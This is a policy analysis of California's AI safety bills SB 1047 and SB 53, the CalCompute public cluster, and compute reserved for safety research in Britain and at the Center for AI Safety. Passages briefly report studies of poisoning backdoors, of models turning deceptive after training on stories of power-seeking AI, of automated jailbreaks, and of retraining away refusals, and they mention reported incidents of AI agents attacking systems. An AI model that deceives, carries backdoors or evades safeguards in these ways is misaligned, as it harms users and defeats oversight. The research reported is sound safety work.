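California's legislature has passed two bills that combine public compute with oversight of frontier AI developers, while Congress has yet to vote on one. SB 1047, in 2024, would have placed demanding safety duties on developers and begun planning a public computing cluster called CalCompute, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53, in 2025, kept CalCompute, imposed much lighter duties and became law. Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote both bills, and many of the same organizations lobbied on them. California is therefore the best American test, though a rough one, of whether a public cluster wins allies for oversight.

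### What the bills promised

The first version of SB 1047 directed the state's technology department to create CalCompute with the help of consultants. The final version only set up a consortium to write a plan and did not require anyone to buy chips. According to LegiPlex's *California 2023-2024 Regular Session*, even the consortium provision would take effect only if a budget act funded it. SB 53 repeats this arrangement with a deadline one year later, January 1, 2027.

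The plan must estimate the cost of building and running CalCompute, suggest funding sources, propose rules for choosing users and disclose any deals with technology companies, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill as it stood that April. CalCompute must also own and host its cloud platform, which seems to rule out renting one from Amazon or Google.

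The consortium's 14 seats suggest who was meant to benefit. Universities and national laboratories get four, technical experts four, unions three, and public-interest advocates such as ethicists and consumer groups three. The consortium must try to place the cluster within the University of California. Startups and open-source developers have no seats of their own, although the bills' supporters often mentioned startups as future users.

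### A sponsor that cared about market power

SB 1047 had three sponsors, the California term for outside organizations that help write and promote a bill. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the youth-led group Encode Justice were concerned mainly with catastrophic risk. Economic Security California Action came from a different movement, which campaigns for guaranteed income and against monopoly.

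Its argument appears in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for an April 2024 hearing. It wrote that Amazon, Google and Microsoft control access to cloud computing and large models, two of the most expensive things an AI company needs. The three companies also own suppliers and customers of AI developers, so they can offer better prices to the firms they favor, while startups without such backing pay more.

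At that stage, the bill would have required frontier developers and the operators of large computing clusters to publish uniform prices, and barred them from discriminating unlawfully between customers. Operators could still have given academics and public bodies free or discounted access. CalCompute would have added a supplier outside the big companies' control.

Economic Security California Action gave the safety groups a partner whose reasons for supporting the bill did not depend on believing in rogue AI. The trade group Chamber of Progress was arguing that the bill's safety rules would protect incumbents. Having an antimonopoly group among the campaign's leaders helped answer that charge, because it made the campaign harder to dismiss as a front for the largest labs.

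Economic Security California Action stayed on as a sponsor of SB 53, which has no pricing rules. CalCompute was by then the main part of the bill that dealt with market power, so the group's continued sponsorship is the best evidence that CalCompute kept an ally in the coalition. It is weaker evidence that CalCompute was a concession, because a sponsor helps design a bill from the start. The group may have contributed CalCompute itself, rather than being offered it by the safety groups in return for support.

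CalCompute may also have appealed to unions. The California Federation of Labor Unions and SEIU California, which represents service workers, both supported SB 53. They may have valued the three seats and the instruction to favor public employees when staffing the cluster. But the bill also protected employees who report dangers, which is a more obvious reason for a union to support it.

### The Electronic Frontier Foundation's counteroffer

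*S.B. 1047*, a letter from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) to the Senate Judiciary Committee dated March 26, 2024, gives the group's position as "support if amended." The EFF, a civil liberties group in San Francisco, would back the bill only if Wiener changed it.

EFF wanted to keep CalCompute and build the bill around it. It wrote that a public alternative could set high standards for privacy and harm reduction and counter a market in which only large companies can afford to take part. In EFF's view, California would have to fund the cluster fully so that the cluster would not be beholden to the companies it was supposed to compete with. EFF also applauded the sponsors' goals of competition and fairness and thought developers should assess the risks of their systems as standard practice.

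It objected to most of the machinery for enforcing safety:

- The definitions were vague. A reportable incident included a "sustained sequence of unsafe behavior," and the bill defined neither half of the phrase.
- Developers could face criminal penalties for wrongly predicting that a model was safe.
- Operators of computing clusters would have had to collect personal information about customers and keep records for seven years, which the state could demand.
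- A required shutdown mechanism might let officials interfere with models that people were using lawfully.

EFF supported its complaint about vagueness with an example from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. The text of a phishing email can look exactly like an ordinary message about a deadline. The harmful part is the web page it links to, which the model is not given. A developer could reliably prevent the model from writing phishing emails only by preventing it from writing emails at all. Much of a model's safety therefore depends on how people use it, which a developer cannot certify in advance.

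The committee's staff agreed that parts of the bill were arguably too vague. The objection about criminal penalties was probably overstated, because the bill made developers certify their findings under penalty of perjury, and perjury normally requires a knowing falsehood. The bill also excused developers who reported an honest mistake within 30 days of finishing training and stopped running the model. EFF answered that the problem might take longer than 30 days to appear.

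Safety advocates who hope to win oversight by offering public compute need allies who want the compute enough to accept the oversight. EFF proposed keeping the compute and dropping most of the oversight. If Wiener had agreed, he would have gained a respected supporter, but the bill would no longer have done what two of its three sponsors wanted.

SB 53 later met many of EFF's demands. It kept CalCompute and dropped the perjury rule, the customer checks and the shutdown mechanism. But the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a September analysis of the bill, does not list EFF among the supporters or opponents. This may be because CalCompute lacked the full funding EFF had insisted on, or because EFF had other priorities.

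Industry groups also liked CalCompute but opposed the bill that contained it. Chamber of Progress commended the inclusion of CalCompute in SB 1047 while denouncing the safety duties as a response to "imagined threats." TechNet and the Software & Information Industry Association also opposed the bill, less than five months after signing the letter that asked House members to cosponsor the CREATE AI Act. These groups apparently did support public compute, but not as part of a bill that regulated their members.

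### Researchers who wanted compute and opposed the bill

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, had campaigned for a national research cloud and served on the federal task force that designed the NAIRR. To show why California needed CalCompute, the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of SB 1047 quoted her as saying in a Washington Post article that the public sector was falling far behind industry in resources and talent.

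A few months later, Li came out against SB 1047 in an August 2024 essay in Fortune. She argued that the bill would hold developers responsible for other people's misuse of their models, discourage companies from releasing models openly, and hurt academic research. She thought its shutdown requirement would further hold back students and researchers who already had far less data and compute than large companies.

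Li's position makes sense given what academics use. A university group with a few dozen GPUs can't train a large model, so it downloads one released by a company and studies or modifies it. If legal risk persuaded companies to stop releasing such models, the group would immediately lose its main research material. In return, it could apply for time on a cluster that nobody had yet designed. Wiener had by then limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control, which weakened part of Li's case, but the worry about liability remained.

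The AI Alliance, a coalition of companies and universities that IBM and Meta launched in 2023, likewise supported the NAIRR and objected to SB 1047. It stressed that a developer loses control of an open-weight model once others download it, so nobody could promise to shut down every copy. Meta's role gives the alliance a commercial motive that Li did not have, but smaller open-source organizations raised similar concerns. Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Mozilla wrote jointly to legislators about the bill's effect on open development.

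Academics were divided. Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun opposed the bill, and researchers at the University of California and Caltech published open letters against it, although the University of California was the likely home of CalCompute. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell supported it. In the statements that the Senate committee printed, Hinton and Bengio gave safety as their reason and did not mention CalCompute. These prominent researchers, on both sides, seem to have based their positions on their opinions of the bill's duties.

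The University of California is a possible exception. By September 2025 it had registered support for SB 53, which named it as CalCompute's preferred home, and it had more to gain from the cluster than any other listed supporter. But it was not listed in April, when the bill already contained the same provision. The university may have taken time to decide, or it may have valued later additions to the bill.

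### What safety advocates said about the cluster

The Future of Life Institute supported SB 1047 and called CalCompute's vision "promising," but it worried about the clause that let the state accept private donations. It warned that most of the donations would come from the companies the bill was meant to regulate, which could use them to influence the cluster and any later rules. It asked Wiener to limit donors' influence and to prefer public funds where possible. SB 53 nevertheless lets the University of California accept private donations for CalCompute.

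The other safety groups gave the cluster little attention. The Senate committee quoted the Center for AI Safety and Encode Justice at length on SB 1047, and both argued only from the dangers of advanced models. A year later, the sponsors of SB 53 and their allies wrote mainly about protecting whistleblowers. The committee chose which passages to quote, so the full letters may have said more about the cluster.

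Wiener made the fullest case for CalCompute. In 2024 he said that the cluster would let startups, researchers and community groups help develop large AI systems, and so align those systems with Californians' needs. That would bring more people into building AI, which could add to capabilities research. In 2025 he emphasized research into the safe deployment of large models, which would benefit safety directly.

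None of these advocates said that CalCompute set back their own aims, so there is no documented concession. The safety groups may have accepted the cluster to keep Economic Security California Action in the coalition, but that is an inference from who its members were. They could equally have thought that better-equipped universities would make AI safer.

### Why SB 53 met less resistance

CalCompute was in both bills, so it can't by itself explain why one failed and the other passed. Nearly everything else changed.

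| | SB 1047 (vetoed, 2024) | SB 53 (law, 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| CalCompute | A consortium to plan it, if funded | A consortium to plan it, if funded |
| Developers covered | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with the main duties only for firms earning over $500 million a year |
| Main duty | Take reasonable measures to prevent critical harm, and withhold models that pose an unreasonable risk | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report on new models |
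| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required |
| Independent audits | Required | None |
| Largest penalty | 10% of the model's training compute cost, or 30% for repeat offenses | $1 million per violation |
| Checks on cluster customers | Required | None |
| Who adjusts the scope | A new state board | The legislature, on the technology department's advice |

SB 1047 would have let the attorney general seek damages and penalties when a model caused death, injury or serious damage. SB 53 instead penalizes a developer for failing to publish a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework. For a model whose compute cost $1 billion, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to $100 million for a first offense, a hundred times the limit in SB 53.

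Wiener made several of these cuts late, to satisfy opponents. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, by September 2025 he had given up an earlier version of SB 53's independent audits from 2030, $100 million revenue threshold, penalties of up to $10 million and protections for contractors who reported dangers. He had also given up the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers. The sponsors thus weakened the oversight itself to get the bill passed, which was a larger sacrifice than offering public compute. In the inequality set out earlier, Wiener raised the chance of passage by lowering V, the value of the law.

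The two campaigns also differed in how strongly Anthropic supported them. In August 2024 the company wrote that the benefits of SB 1047 probably outweighed its costs, but it did not fully endorse the bill. It endorsed SB 53 outright, saying that the bill relied on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047. Anthropic said that it and several competitors already did most of what SB 53 required, and that a legal duty would stop rivals from gaining an advantage by doing less. The letter that the committee printed does not mention CalCompute, which is of little use to an AI company with more than a million chips.

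The governor mattered more than any lobby, because both bills passed the legislature by large majorities. In his veto message, Newsom objected that SB 1047 targeted only the largest models, ignored how people would use them, and was not backed by enough evidence. He did not cite CalCompute as a reason. He then asked three experts to write a report on frontier AI policy: Fei-Fei Li, the Berkeley dean Jennifer Tour Chayes, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Wiener based much of SB 53 on their recommendations.

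This probably did more for the bill's standing among academics than the cluster did. A critic who helps write the principles behind a law has less reason to attack it, and other professors can more easily trust the result. It also gave Newsom the scientific backing he had asked for. But it did not bind legislators to everything the experts recommended. SB 53 lost its audit requirement even though the experts had stressed the value of independent evaluation.

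In April 2025, SB 53 contained only CalCompute and whistleblower protections. The Senate Judiciary Committee had received no timely opposition, and another committee had approved the bill 13 to 0. Wiener then added duties to publish safety plans and report incidents. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, by July Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups opposed it unless Wiener amended it. CalCompute had not changed, so the new duties almost certainly caused the new opposition.

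Registered support also grew, from 16 names in April to more than 50 in September. Some of that growth is normal, because bills usually gain endorsements as they advance. But supporters who mainly wanted the cluster could have registered in April, when it was half of the bill, and had little reason to wait for rules on incident reports.

The trade groups that were still critical in September sent a joint letter thanking Wiener for his amendments and asking for changes to the revenue threshold, trade secret protections, whistleblower rules and penalties. In the passages that the committee printed, they neither thanked him for CalCompute nor complained about it.

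### What California has delivered

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The duties on developers took effect in 2026. The section on CalCompute takes effect only if the legislature appropriates money for it, which it has not done.

StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (2026) reported on December 1 that the initiative had dropped out of the state's budget during a review in May 2026. The Government Operations Agency (GovOps), which oversees the state's administrative departments, was supposed to assemble the consortium. After the omission, an independent group that had been working with the agency organized one itself, with GovOps's approval. The group includes researchers from seven California universities. One participant is Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, which Li co-directs.

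This consortium lacks some of the guarantees in the statute. SB 53 reserves three seats for unions and three for public-interest advocates, and lets legislative leaders fill them. Those rules take effect only with funding, so a volunteer consortium does not have to include unions. The consortium also has no public budget.

The consortium's director, Daniel Romo, told StateScoop that the group would publish its findings by January 1, 2027, SB 53's deadline for a plan. The Government Operations Agency's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, an entry in the state's register of reports to the legislature, lists the same deadline and shows no filing so far. Romo's group is mapping the state's existing computers, who uses them and who still lacks access. It hopes to keep the map up to date and help institutions share what they have, which would be useful but would not add any chips.

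KQED's *Why California’s Universities Are Setting Up Their Own AI Data Centers* (2026) reported in November that the University of California and the state's community colleges, both intended users of CalCompute, are discussing larger AI systems of their own while they continue to work with commercial providers. The state also turned to a commercial provider in June, a month after CalCompute dropped out of the budget, when Newsom announced a contract that lets state agencies use Anthropic's Claude at half price.

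### A surcharge on safety checks

On November 16, 2026, GovOps published recommendations that would give CalCompute a new role and a source of income. Newsom had ordered the recommendations in September through the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), after reports that people had apparently tried to use AI to make biological weapons and that AI agents had defeated companies' security controls. The agency proposed mandatory safety standards, an emergency power to shut down dangerous models, and limits on AI that designs its own successors.

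The plan relies on independent verification organizations, private bodies that test AI models for safety risks. California had just passed SB 813, which requires GovOps to certify such organizations by January 1, 2028, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). The agency now wants developers to undergo this testing throughout training, development and deployment.

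According to StateScoop, GovOps recommends that CalCompute be a publicly owned and operated cluster on which independent researchers could test advanced AI systems, check whether safety measures work and look for security flaws. A surcharge on the fees developers would pay to the verification organizations would fund the cluster.

Independent testing is expensive enough to justify public funding for compute. The Next Web reported that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used about $400,000 in credits for running a model when it investigated an incident in which OpenAI's models had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI supplied the credits free. An investigator that needs free credits from the company it is investigating isn't fully independent. Public money would reduce that dependence, although testers of a closed model would still need structured access to it.

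The likely income from a surcharge on developers' fees is hard to judge because the agency's proposal doesn't settle whether developers would pay the verifiers. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted in Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), praised the agency's report but noted that it leaves the legislature to decide who pays and selects the verifiers. To use invented figures, if developers paid $100 million a year and the surcharge was 10%, CalCompute would receive $10 million. At an assumed $2.50 per GPU hour, that would pay for 4 million hours, or about 460 chips running all year.

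A fleet of that size would be valuable to safety testers but would do much less for the thousands of academics and small organizations that CalCompute was originally meant to serve. It would be less than a tenth the size of the NAIRR pilot, which serves the whole country. No money would arrive until the state had certified verifiers and developers had started paying them, which could take until 2028.

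California's tax rules could narrow the cluster's purpose further. Under Proposition 26, which voters passed in 2010, most charges that the state imposes count as taxes and need a two-thirds vote in each house, with an exception for the reasonable cost of inspections and audits. A surcharge that funded only safety testing would have a stronger case for that exception than one that also funded a startup's language model. The threshold could matter because SB 1047 received 48 votes in the Assembly, where two-thirds is 54.

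A cluster that served only safety testers would no longer attract the allies CalCompute had in 2024. It would be part of frontier oversight, paid for by the developers being overseen. Romo said he supported the agency's recommendations but called safety testing "such a small aspect" of his group's work. The group's larger aim is to give communities some control over AI, and he said many of the people he had consulted felt helpless. An ally with that aim might see a safety-only cluster as a broken promise.

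CalCompute has also received little attention. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) led with four new measures: shutdown authority, baseline standards, third-party oversight and limits on self-improving AI. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to work with the legislature from January on standards, verification, incident reporting and shutdown powers, but his published statement does not mention public compute. As of early December 2026, the surcharge is a recommendation, and no bill contains it.

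### What an unfunded promise does to a bargain

A possible ally has to judge what a promise of compute is worth before accepting the oversight that comes with it. Let B be the value of a working cluster to that ally, f the chance that the state will pay for it, and c the cost to the ally of the oversight in the same bill. Joining makes sense if

f × B > c.

Suppose B is 10 and c is 3, again invented numbers. An ally who thinks funding is 80% likely expects a benefit of 8, which is more than c, and joins. An ally who has watched CalCompute drop out of a budget might put the chance at 20%. The expected benefit is then 2, which is less than c, so the cluster no longer justifies supporting the bill.

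Without funding, CalCompute also carries less risk and less benefit for safety advocates, because an unbuilt cluster adds no risk from training models and gives safety researchers no compute. An unfunded promise can appeal strongly to a safety group that dislikes capabilities research, since it may please a partner such as Economic Security California Action while conceding almost nothing. But the group can't keep making the same offer, because professors and open-source developers can see that SB 53 has regulated frontier developers since the start of 2026 while CalCompute has no money, and they will value the next offer less.

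Safety advocates can repair some of this by lobbying for the appropriation after their bill becomes law. Encode, a sponsor of both bills, and the Economic Security Project are partners in a coalition campaigning for CalCompute's funding. This is better evidence of good faith than an endorsement while the bill was pending, because Encode no longer needs anyone's vote for SB 53. The evidence would be stronger if Encode put money into the campaign or used political favors to help it, since lending its name takes little effort.

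Legislators could also make the bargain firmer by delaying the safety duties until the state funds the cluster. This would protect the cluster's supporters, but anyone who could block the appropriation could then block the oversight too, so safety advocates would be foolish to accept it. A simpler option is to put the money in the bill itself. But an appropriation from the state's general fund outside the budget process needs a two-thirds vote in each house, and the added cost gives legislators another reason to vote no.

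The proposed surcharge has an advantage over both because the cluster's income would depend on the verification law staying in force. If an AI company later tried to get that law repealed, every university laboratory with time on CalCompute would risk losing its computing budget. Those laboratories, including ones run by professors who had opposed SB 1047, would then have a lasting reason to defend safety checks. To win their support, the legislature would have to let researchers outside safety use some of the machine, which is the use that Proposition 26 makes hardest to fund and that safety advocates have the most reason to fear.

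## Compute reserved for safety work in Britain and at the Center for AI Safety

Safety advocates can lower the risk of backing public compute by asking that some of it be reserved for safety research. The 2025 House version of the CREATE AI Act would have reserved an unspecified share. Britain guarantees its AI Security Institute (AISI) time on a public supercomputer, and the Center for AI Safety runs a private cluster mainly for safety researchers. Reserved compute should do more for safety than open-access compute, but it offers less to the professors and startups whose support advocates want.

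### What researchers asked of the Future of Compute Review

In 2022 an independent panel began reviewing Britain's compute needs for the government. Staff at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (a London think tank), the University of Cambridge (including its Centre for the Study of Existential Risk) and the AI company Anthropic submitted a response, *Future of compute review* (Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues, 2022). They asked for more academic compute, especially for people working on AI safety, security and beneficial applications, and expected better-equipped academics to scrutinize commercial AI more closely. They also urged the government to monitor how developers use compute, because chips are easier to count than data, algorithms or talent.

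GovAI, an AI policy nonprofit then based in Oxford, responded separately in *Future of Compute Review* (Heim and Anderljung, 2022). Heim and Anderljung asked whether academics might do better with money, which they could spend on staff, data or chips. They also gave reasons for supplying compute directly. A government can negotiate lower prices than a single researcher, and university purchasing rules can make compute hard to buy. If the government did supply compute, they wanted stricter reviews for larger allocations.

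The panel's report, published in March 2023, recommended an AI Research Resource (AIRR) to narrow the gap between academia and industry. Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues (2023), in *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review*, welcomed the AIRR but called the report a missed opportunity. It acknowledged the risks of compute-intensive AI in one short paragraph and recommended nothing practical to reduce them. They proposed four measures:

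- Researchers who wanted large amounts of AIRR compute would have to show that they would use it responsibly, or submit their systems to outside review.
- AI companies would report training runs above a very high threshold, and might later need a license for them.
- Compute providers would check the identity and record of customers who bought very large amounts.
- The AIRR would give academics access to private labs' frontier models as well as chips.

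In the reply, Whittlestone and colleagues supported public compute and asked for frontier oversight, but they did not make one depend on the other. Several signatories had already backed an AIRR in their 2022 evidence and thought it useful in itself, so their support was not a concession. The signatories included two GovAI researchers and one OpenAI employee, Girish Sastry, but they did not commit any organization, and GovAI noted that the reply did not represent its views. Four of the five signatories later helped write *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a long overview of the subject by Sastry, Heim and colleagues.

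### What Britain built, and who gets to use it

The government launched the AIRR in late 2023, following the panel's sixth recommendation, according to *£300 million to launch first phase of new AI Research Resource* by UKRI, Britain's main public funder of research. The largest AIRR machine, Isambard-AI, cost £225 million and opened in July 2025. In its first year it ran about 1,000 projects for more than 4,000 users, according to the University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer*.

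The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* promised the institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI), priority access to the AIRR. In its 2025 roadmap, the government replaced that promise with a dedicated track. AISI decides how to use the computing time, which it needs for evaluating models, attacking them to find weaknesses and analyzing frontier risks. It therefore doesn't have to compete with cancer researchers for time each time it has a new project.

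Most of the other routes serve science and business.

| User or route | Compute on offer | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | A guaranteed track, with no size given in the roadmap | Safety and security research |
| Startups backed by the government's Sovereign AI Fund | Doubled in June 2026 | Building British AI companies |
| AI open access call, 2026 | Up to 8 million GPU hours | Six scientific priorities |
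| Innovator route, closed January 2026 | 2 million GPU hours | Ambitious AI research and development |

The UK government's *AI open access call* lists six priorities: AI for scientific discovery, engineering biology, fusion, materials, medicine and quantum technology. Safety is not among them, though a safety project could perhaps qualify as AI for scientific discovery, since that category covers new algorithms. For the Innovator route, UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Dawn AIRR supercomputers* invited projects that "will expand AI capabilities and push current AI boundaries."

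Applicants for the larger Innovator awards who have not used the AIRR before must spend a month proving that their project can run at scale. Applicants also have to discuss ethics and responsible research, but neither call requires the outside safety review of the finished system that the 2023 reply requested.

Startups have requested more GPU hours than Isambard-AI can supply in a year. Its 5,448 chips provide about 47.7 million hours a year running nonstop. In three months, the fund received more than 200 applications for a total of 67 million hours, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). Some applicants wanted to build frontier models. One successful applicant, Cosine, received 500,000 hours to train a coding model, according to Tarre's *UK backs Cosine with GPU hours for sovereign AI push* (2026). This grant for capabilities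 research is equivalent to nearly four days of the whole machine's time.

### How much of the time goes to safety

The roadmap gives no percentage for AISI, and such a figure would omit safety projects that enter by other routes. The University of Bristol describes two AI security projects among ten examples of work on Isambard-AI. The university chose the ten to show the range of uses, so they can't be used to estimate the share of the machine's time that goes to safety. It gives GPU hours for several of the other projects but for neither of these two. A government-commissioned evaluation of the AIRR's early operation, reported by Salmon (2026) in *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs*, is a better place to look for that share than the university's publicity page.

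Even a small share of Isambard-AI would matter to the field, because 1% provides about 477,000 GPU hours a year, the equivalent of 54 GPUs running continuously. That is many times what a typical academic has.

The two projects show what safety researchers can do with that much compute. The nonprofit Geodesic Research, working with AISI, trained language models from scratch on text that included invented stories about AI. The models behaved worse after training on stories of deceptive, power-seeking AI and better after training on stories of well-behaved AI, even when the positive text was only 0.1% of the training data. AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute studied backdoors, hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model through its training data. About 250 poisoned documents were enough across a wide range of model sizes, though the researchers had expected larger models to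 need more.

Britain also supports safety research outside the AIRR. AISI's Alignment Project, which funds work on making AI systems behave as intended, offered grants of up to £1 million and a pool of up to £5 million in Amazon cloud credits, according to the UK government. In October 2026 Nvidia promised $250 million of compute over five years for British safety research, according to Radar Digital's *Nvidia announces US$ 250 million for AI safety in the UK* (2026). That would be $50 million a year, which at an assumed $2.50 per GPU hour would buy 20 million hours, or more than two-fifths of Isambard-AI's annual capacity. Nvidia may value its donation at a higher hourly price, which would mean fewer hours.

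A private donation like Nvidia's doesn't reduce the compute available to other users of a public cluster. But Nvidia sells the chips that frontier labs train on, so researchers who depend on its donation may hesitate to recommend limits on compute.

### The Center for AI Safety's cluster

The Center for AI Safety's privately funded cluster is probably the clearest example of reserved access. It had 256 Nvidia A100 chips in September 2025, according to the center's *CAIS Compute Cluster*. An A100 has roughly a third of an H100's computing power, so the cluster equals about 80 H100s, or 1.5% of Isambard-AI. Users pay nothing, and a dedicated team helps them run large models.

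The Center for AI Safety's compute cluster supports work on the safety of machine learning, and the center will consider other topics if applicants can make a case that they affect safety. It used to take applications mainly from professors, according to its *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster*. By September 2025 it accepted new outside applicants only if they held an AI safety grant from the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences. This spares the center much of the work of judging proposals, but it lets one donor decide which newcomers may apply.

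The center names 16 professors among its users, at universities including Berkeley, Stanford, Cambridge and ETH Zurich, and lists about 50 papers. In one, Zou and colleagues showed how to automatically bypass the safeguards of GPT-4 and other models. In another, Pacchiardi and colleagues built a lie detector that asks a language model unrelated follow-up questions after a suspected lie. Some of these researchers might have found other chips, so some of the papers might have been written without the cluster. Still, the list suggests that safety researchers can do a lot with a cluster far too small to train a frontier model.

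### Giving researchers the model instead of the chips

Chips alone give researchers no access to a closed model. In 2022 Anderljung, Heim and Shevlane, in *Compute Funds and Pre-trained Models*, therefore proposed that the NAIRR offer structured access to large models as well as compute. Their plan had four steps:

1. The NAIRR would build a platform where researchers could query models, retrain them on new data, compare their answers and study their internal workings. Developers who wanted more control could keep their models on their own machines and connect them to the platform.
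2. Researchers could spend their NAIRR compute budgets on running any of these models, wherever they were.
3. The NAIRR would gather models, beginning with those that academics had trained on its machines. It could later offer compute or data to government agencies, and payment to companies, in return for access.
4. Operators would watch for misuse. Most models would be easy to use, but researchers would have to apply for the riskier ones and might face limits on what they could ask or change.

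In *Comments on the interim report of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, Heim and Anderljung (2022) also proposed a review system for people who wanted to train models. Small users would describe their project, sign a code of conduct and face occasional spot checks. Large users might need an outside audit and a plan for publishing or withholding the model. The rules would depend on the amount of compute, since models trained with more compute tend to be more capable and are harder to judge in advance.

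The case for model access is partly about cost. Anderljung and colleagues estimated the cost of studying anti-Muslim bias in OpenAI's GPT-3. They assumed 10,000 questions and 10,000 answers of about 20 tokens each, or 400,000 tokens. At OpenAI's price of 6 cents per 1,000 tokens, the study would have cost $24. Even at a more cautious estimate of $100 per study, the money needed to train Gopher, a 2021 DeepMind model, would have paid for five such studies by every AI doctoral student in the United States.

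Testing can be far more expensive now, as METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack showed. But training a frontier model has also become much more expensive, so GovAI's comparison still favors studying existing models.

Model access does not replace chips for every purpose. The Geodesic and backdoor studies required control over the models' training data, which an interface to a finished model would not have provided. Ordinary interfaces also hide a model's internals, although Anderljung and colleagues pointed out that a developer can let outsiders examine them remotely without releasing the weights.

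Misuse is a harder problem. A reader of Shevlane's *Sharing powerful AI models* objected that thorough monitoring could take a lot of labor, and that people with forbidden aims would hide them. In a paper supported by the Center for AI Safety's cluster, Gade and colleagues reduced Meta's Llama 2's refusal rate for harmful requests to below 1% with a few hundred dollars of retraining. A platform that let researchers retrain models would therefore have to keep checking the altered versions.

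The developer's control over access also limits what researchers can study. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) recommended that an independent body mediate access, so that a company could not simply turn away its critics. But companies would still have to share their models with that body. According to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), even AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill.

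The NAIRR pilot has since adopted a modest version of the idea. It offers researchers credits for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to UCR Research Computing's *Using NAIRR Pilot for AI Research*. The credits pay for queries but do not by themselves let researchers inspect a model's internals or test it before release.

### Safety research that makes AI more capable

Reserving compute for safety lowers the added risk only if safety research differs from capabilities research, and the two often overlap. The best-known example is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022), which describes how OpenAI retrained GPT-3 using people's ratings of its answers, partly to make it more truthful and less harmful. People preferred the answers of a retrained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.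 The retraining had also made the model far more useful, and similar training later helped turn language models into commercial chatbots.

Research run on the Center for AI Safety's cluster raises the same difficulty. Berglund and colleagues found that a model trained on sentences like "A is B" often fails to learn that B is A. This helps safety researchers understand how models generalize, but developers also learn of a weakness to fix. Chen and colleagues assembled a large collection of flawed code for training systems to find security holes. Attackers want such systems as much as defenders do.

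Safety research overlaps only partly with research that makes AI more capable. A test for deception, for example, helps a developer build a stronger model much less than a better training method does. Some work that does both is also worth supporting because it improves control over AI more than it speeds up AI development. The people who run a compute reserve can favor such projects by asking applicants what new things their results would let a frontier lab do.

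Reviewers will still make mistakes, and the damage depends heavily on how many applications are real safety projects. Suppose reviewers judge 80% of projects correctly, and 50 of 100 applications are real safety projects. They would accept 40 real projects and 10 others, so a fifth of the accepted projects would be mislabeled. If only 20 of the 100 were real, they would accept 16 real projects and 16 others, and half would be mislabeled. Reserving time for safety work on a crowded machine attracts relabeled projects, because calling a project safety work becomes the easiest way to get time. The University of Bristol says every call for time on Isambard-AI has been oversubscribed.

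If a second, independent check were also right 80% of the time, about 13 real projects and 3 others from the worse pool would pass both checks, so the mislabeled share would return to a fifth. Spot checks after the award would discourage applicants from changing their plans once they had the chips.

### Freed budgets

Free compute for a safety project can support capabilities research even if reviewers judge the project perfectly. A laboratory that would have paid for the safety work itself can now spend that money on something else. Let X be the reserved hours it receives, s the fraction of them that it would otherwise have bought, and k the fraction of the savings that it spends on capabilities research. At equal prices, the reserve adds

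s × k × X

hours of capabilities research. If a company receives 100,000 hours, would have bought 60% of them and spends half its savings on capabilities, the reserve adds 30,000 hours of capabilities research. Safety research gains only 40,000 hours, because the company would have paid for the other 60,000 anyway.

This objection applies most strongly to giving compute to rich companies. Most academics have no budget for cloud computing, so for them s is close to zero and there is little money to free. AISI does not build frontier models, so any savings it makes are unlikely to go into capabilities research. An advocate can therefore avoid most of the problem by reserving time for users who could not otherwise do the work.

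When a machine is already fully used, each hour reserved for safety research displaces an hour of other work. If some of that work would have been capabilities research, displacing it further reduces risk. This benefit disappears if the government buys extra chips to make room.

### Fewer allies, but a cheaper bargain

Reserving a sixth of Isambard-AI for safety would use about 8 million GPU hours a year, as much as the entire 2026 open access call offered. This would displace the work of people whom safety advocates might win as allies, such as materials scientists and startup founders, and give them reason to resent it. Safety researchers would be pleased, but most of them probably support frontier oversight already.

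Advocates can accept some loss of support in exchange for a reserved cluster because it brings more direct benefit and adds less risk than an open one. In the earlier invented example, with a law worth 1,000 units, backing an open cluster leaves advocates 5 units ahead if it raises the law's chance of passing by 3 percentage points. If reserving half the cluster raised the direct benefit from 5 units to 15 and lowered the added risk from 30 to 20, advocates would be equally well off with an increase of only 1 point.

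If advocates reserved the whole cluster for safety work, the direct benefit might exceed the risk. But the cluster would then be ordinary safety funding rather than a concession, and few people outside the field would have a reason to thank them for it.

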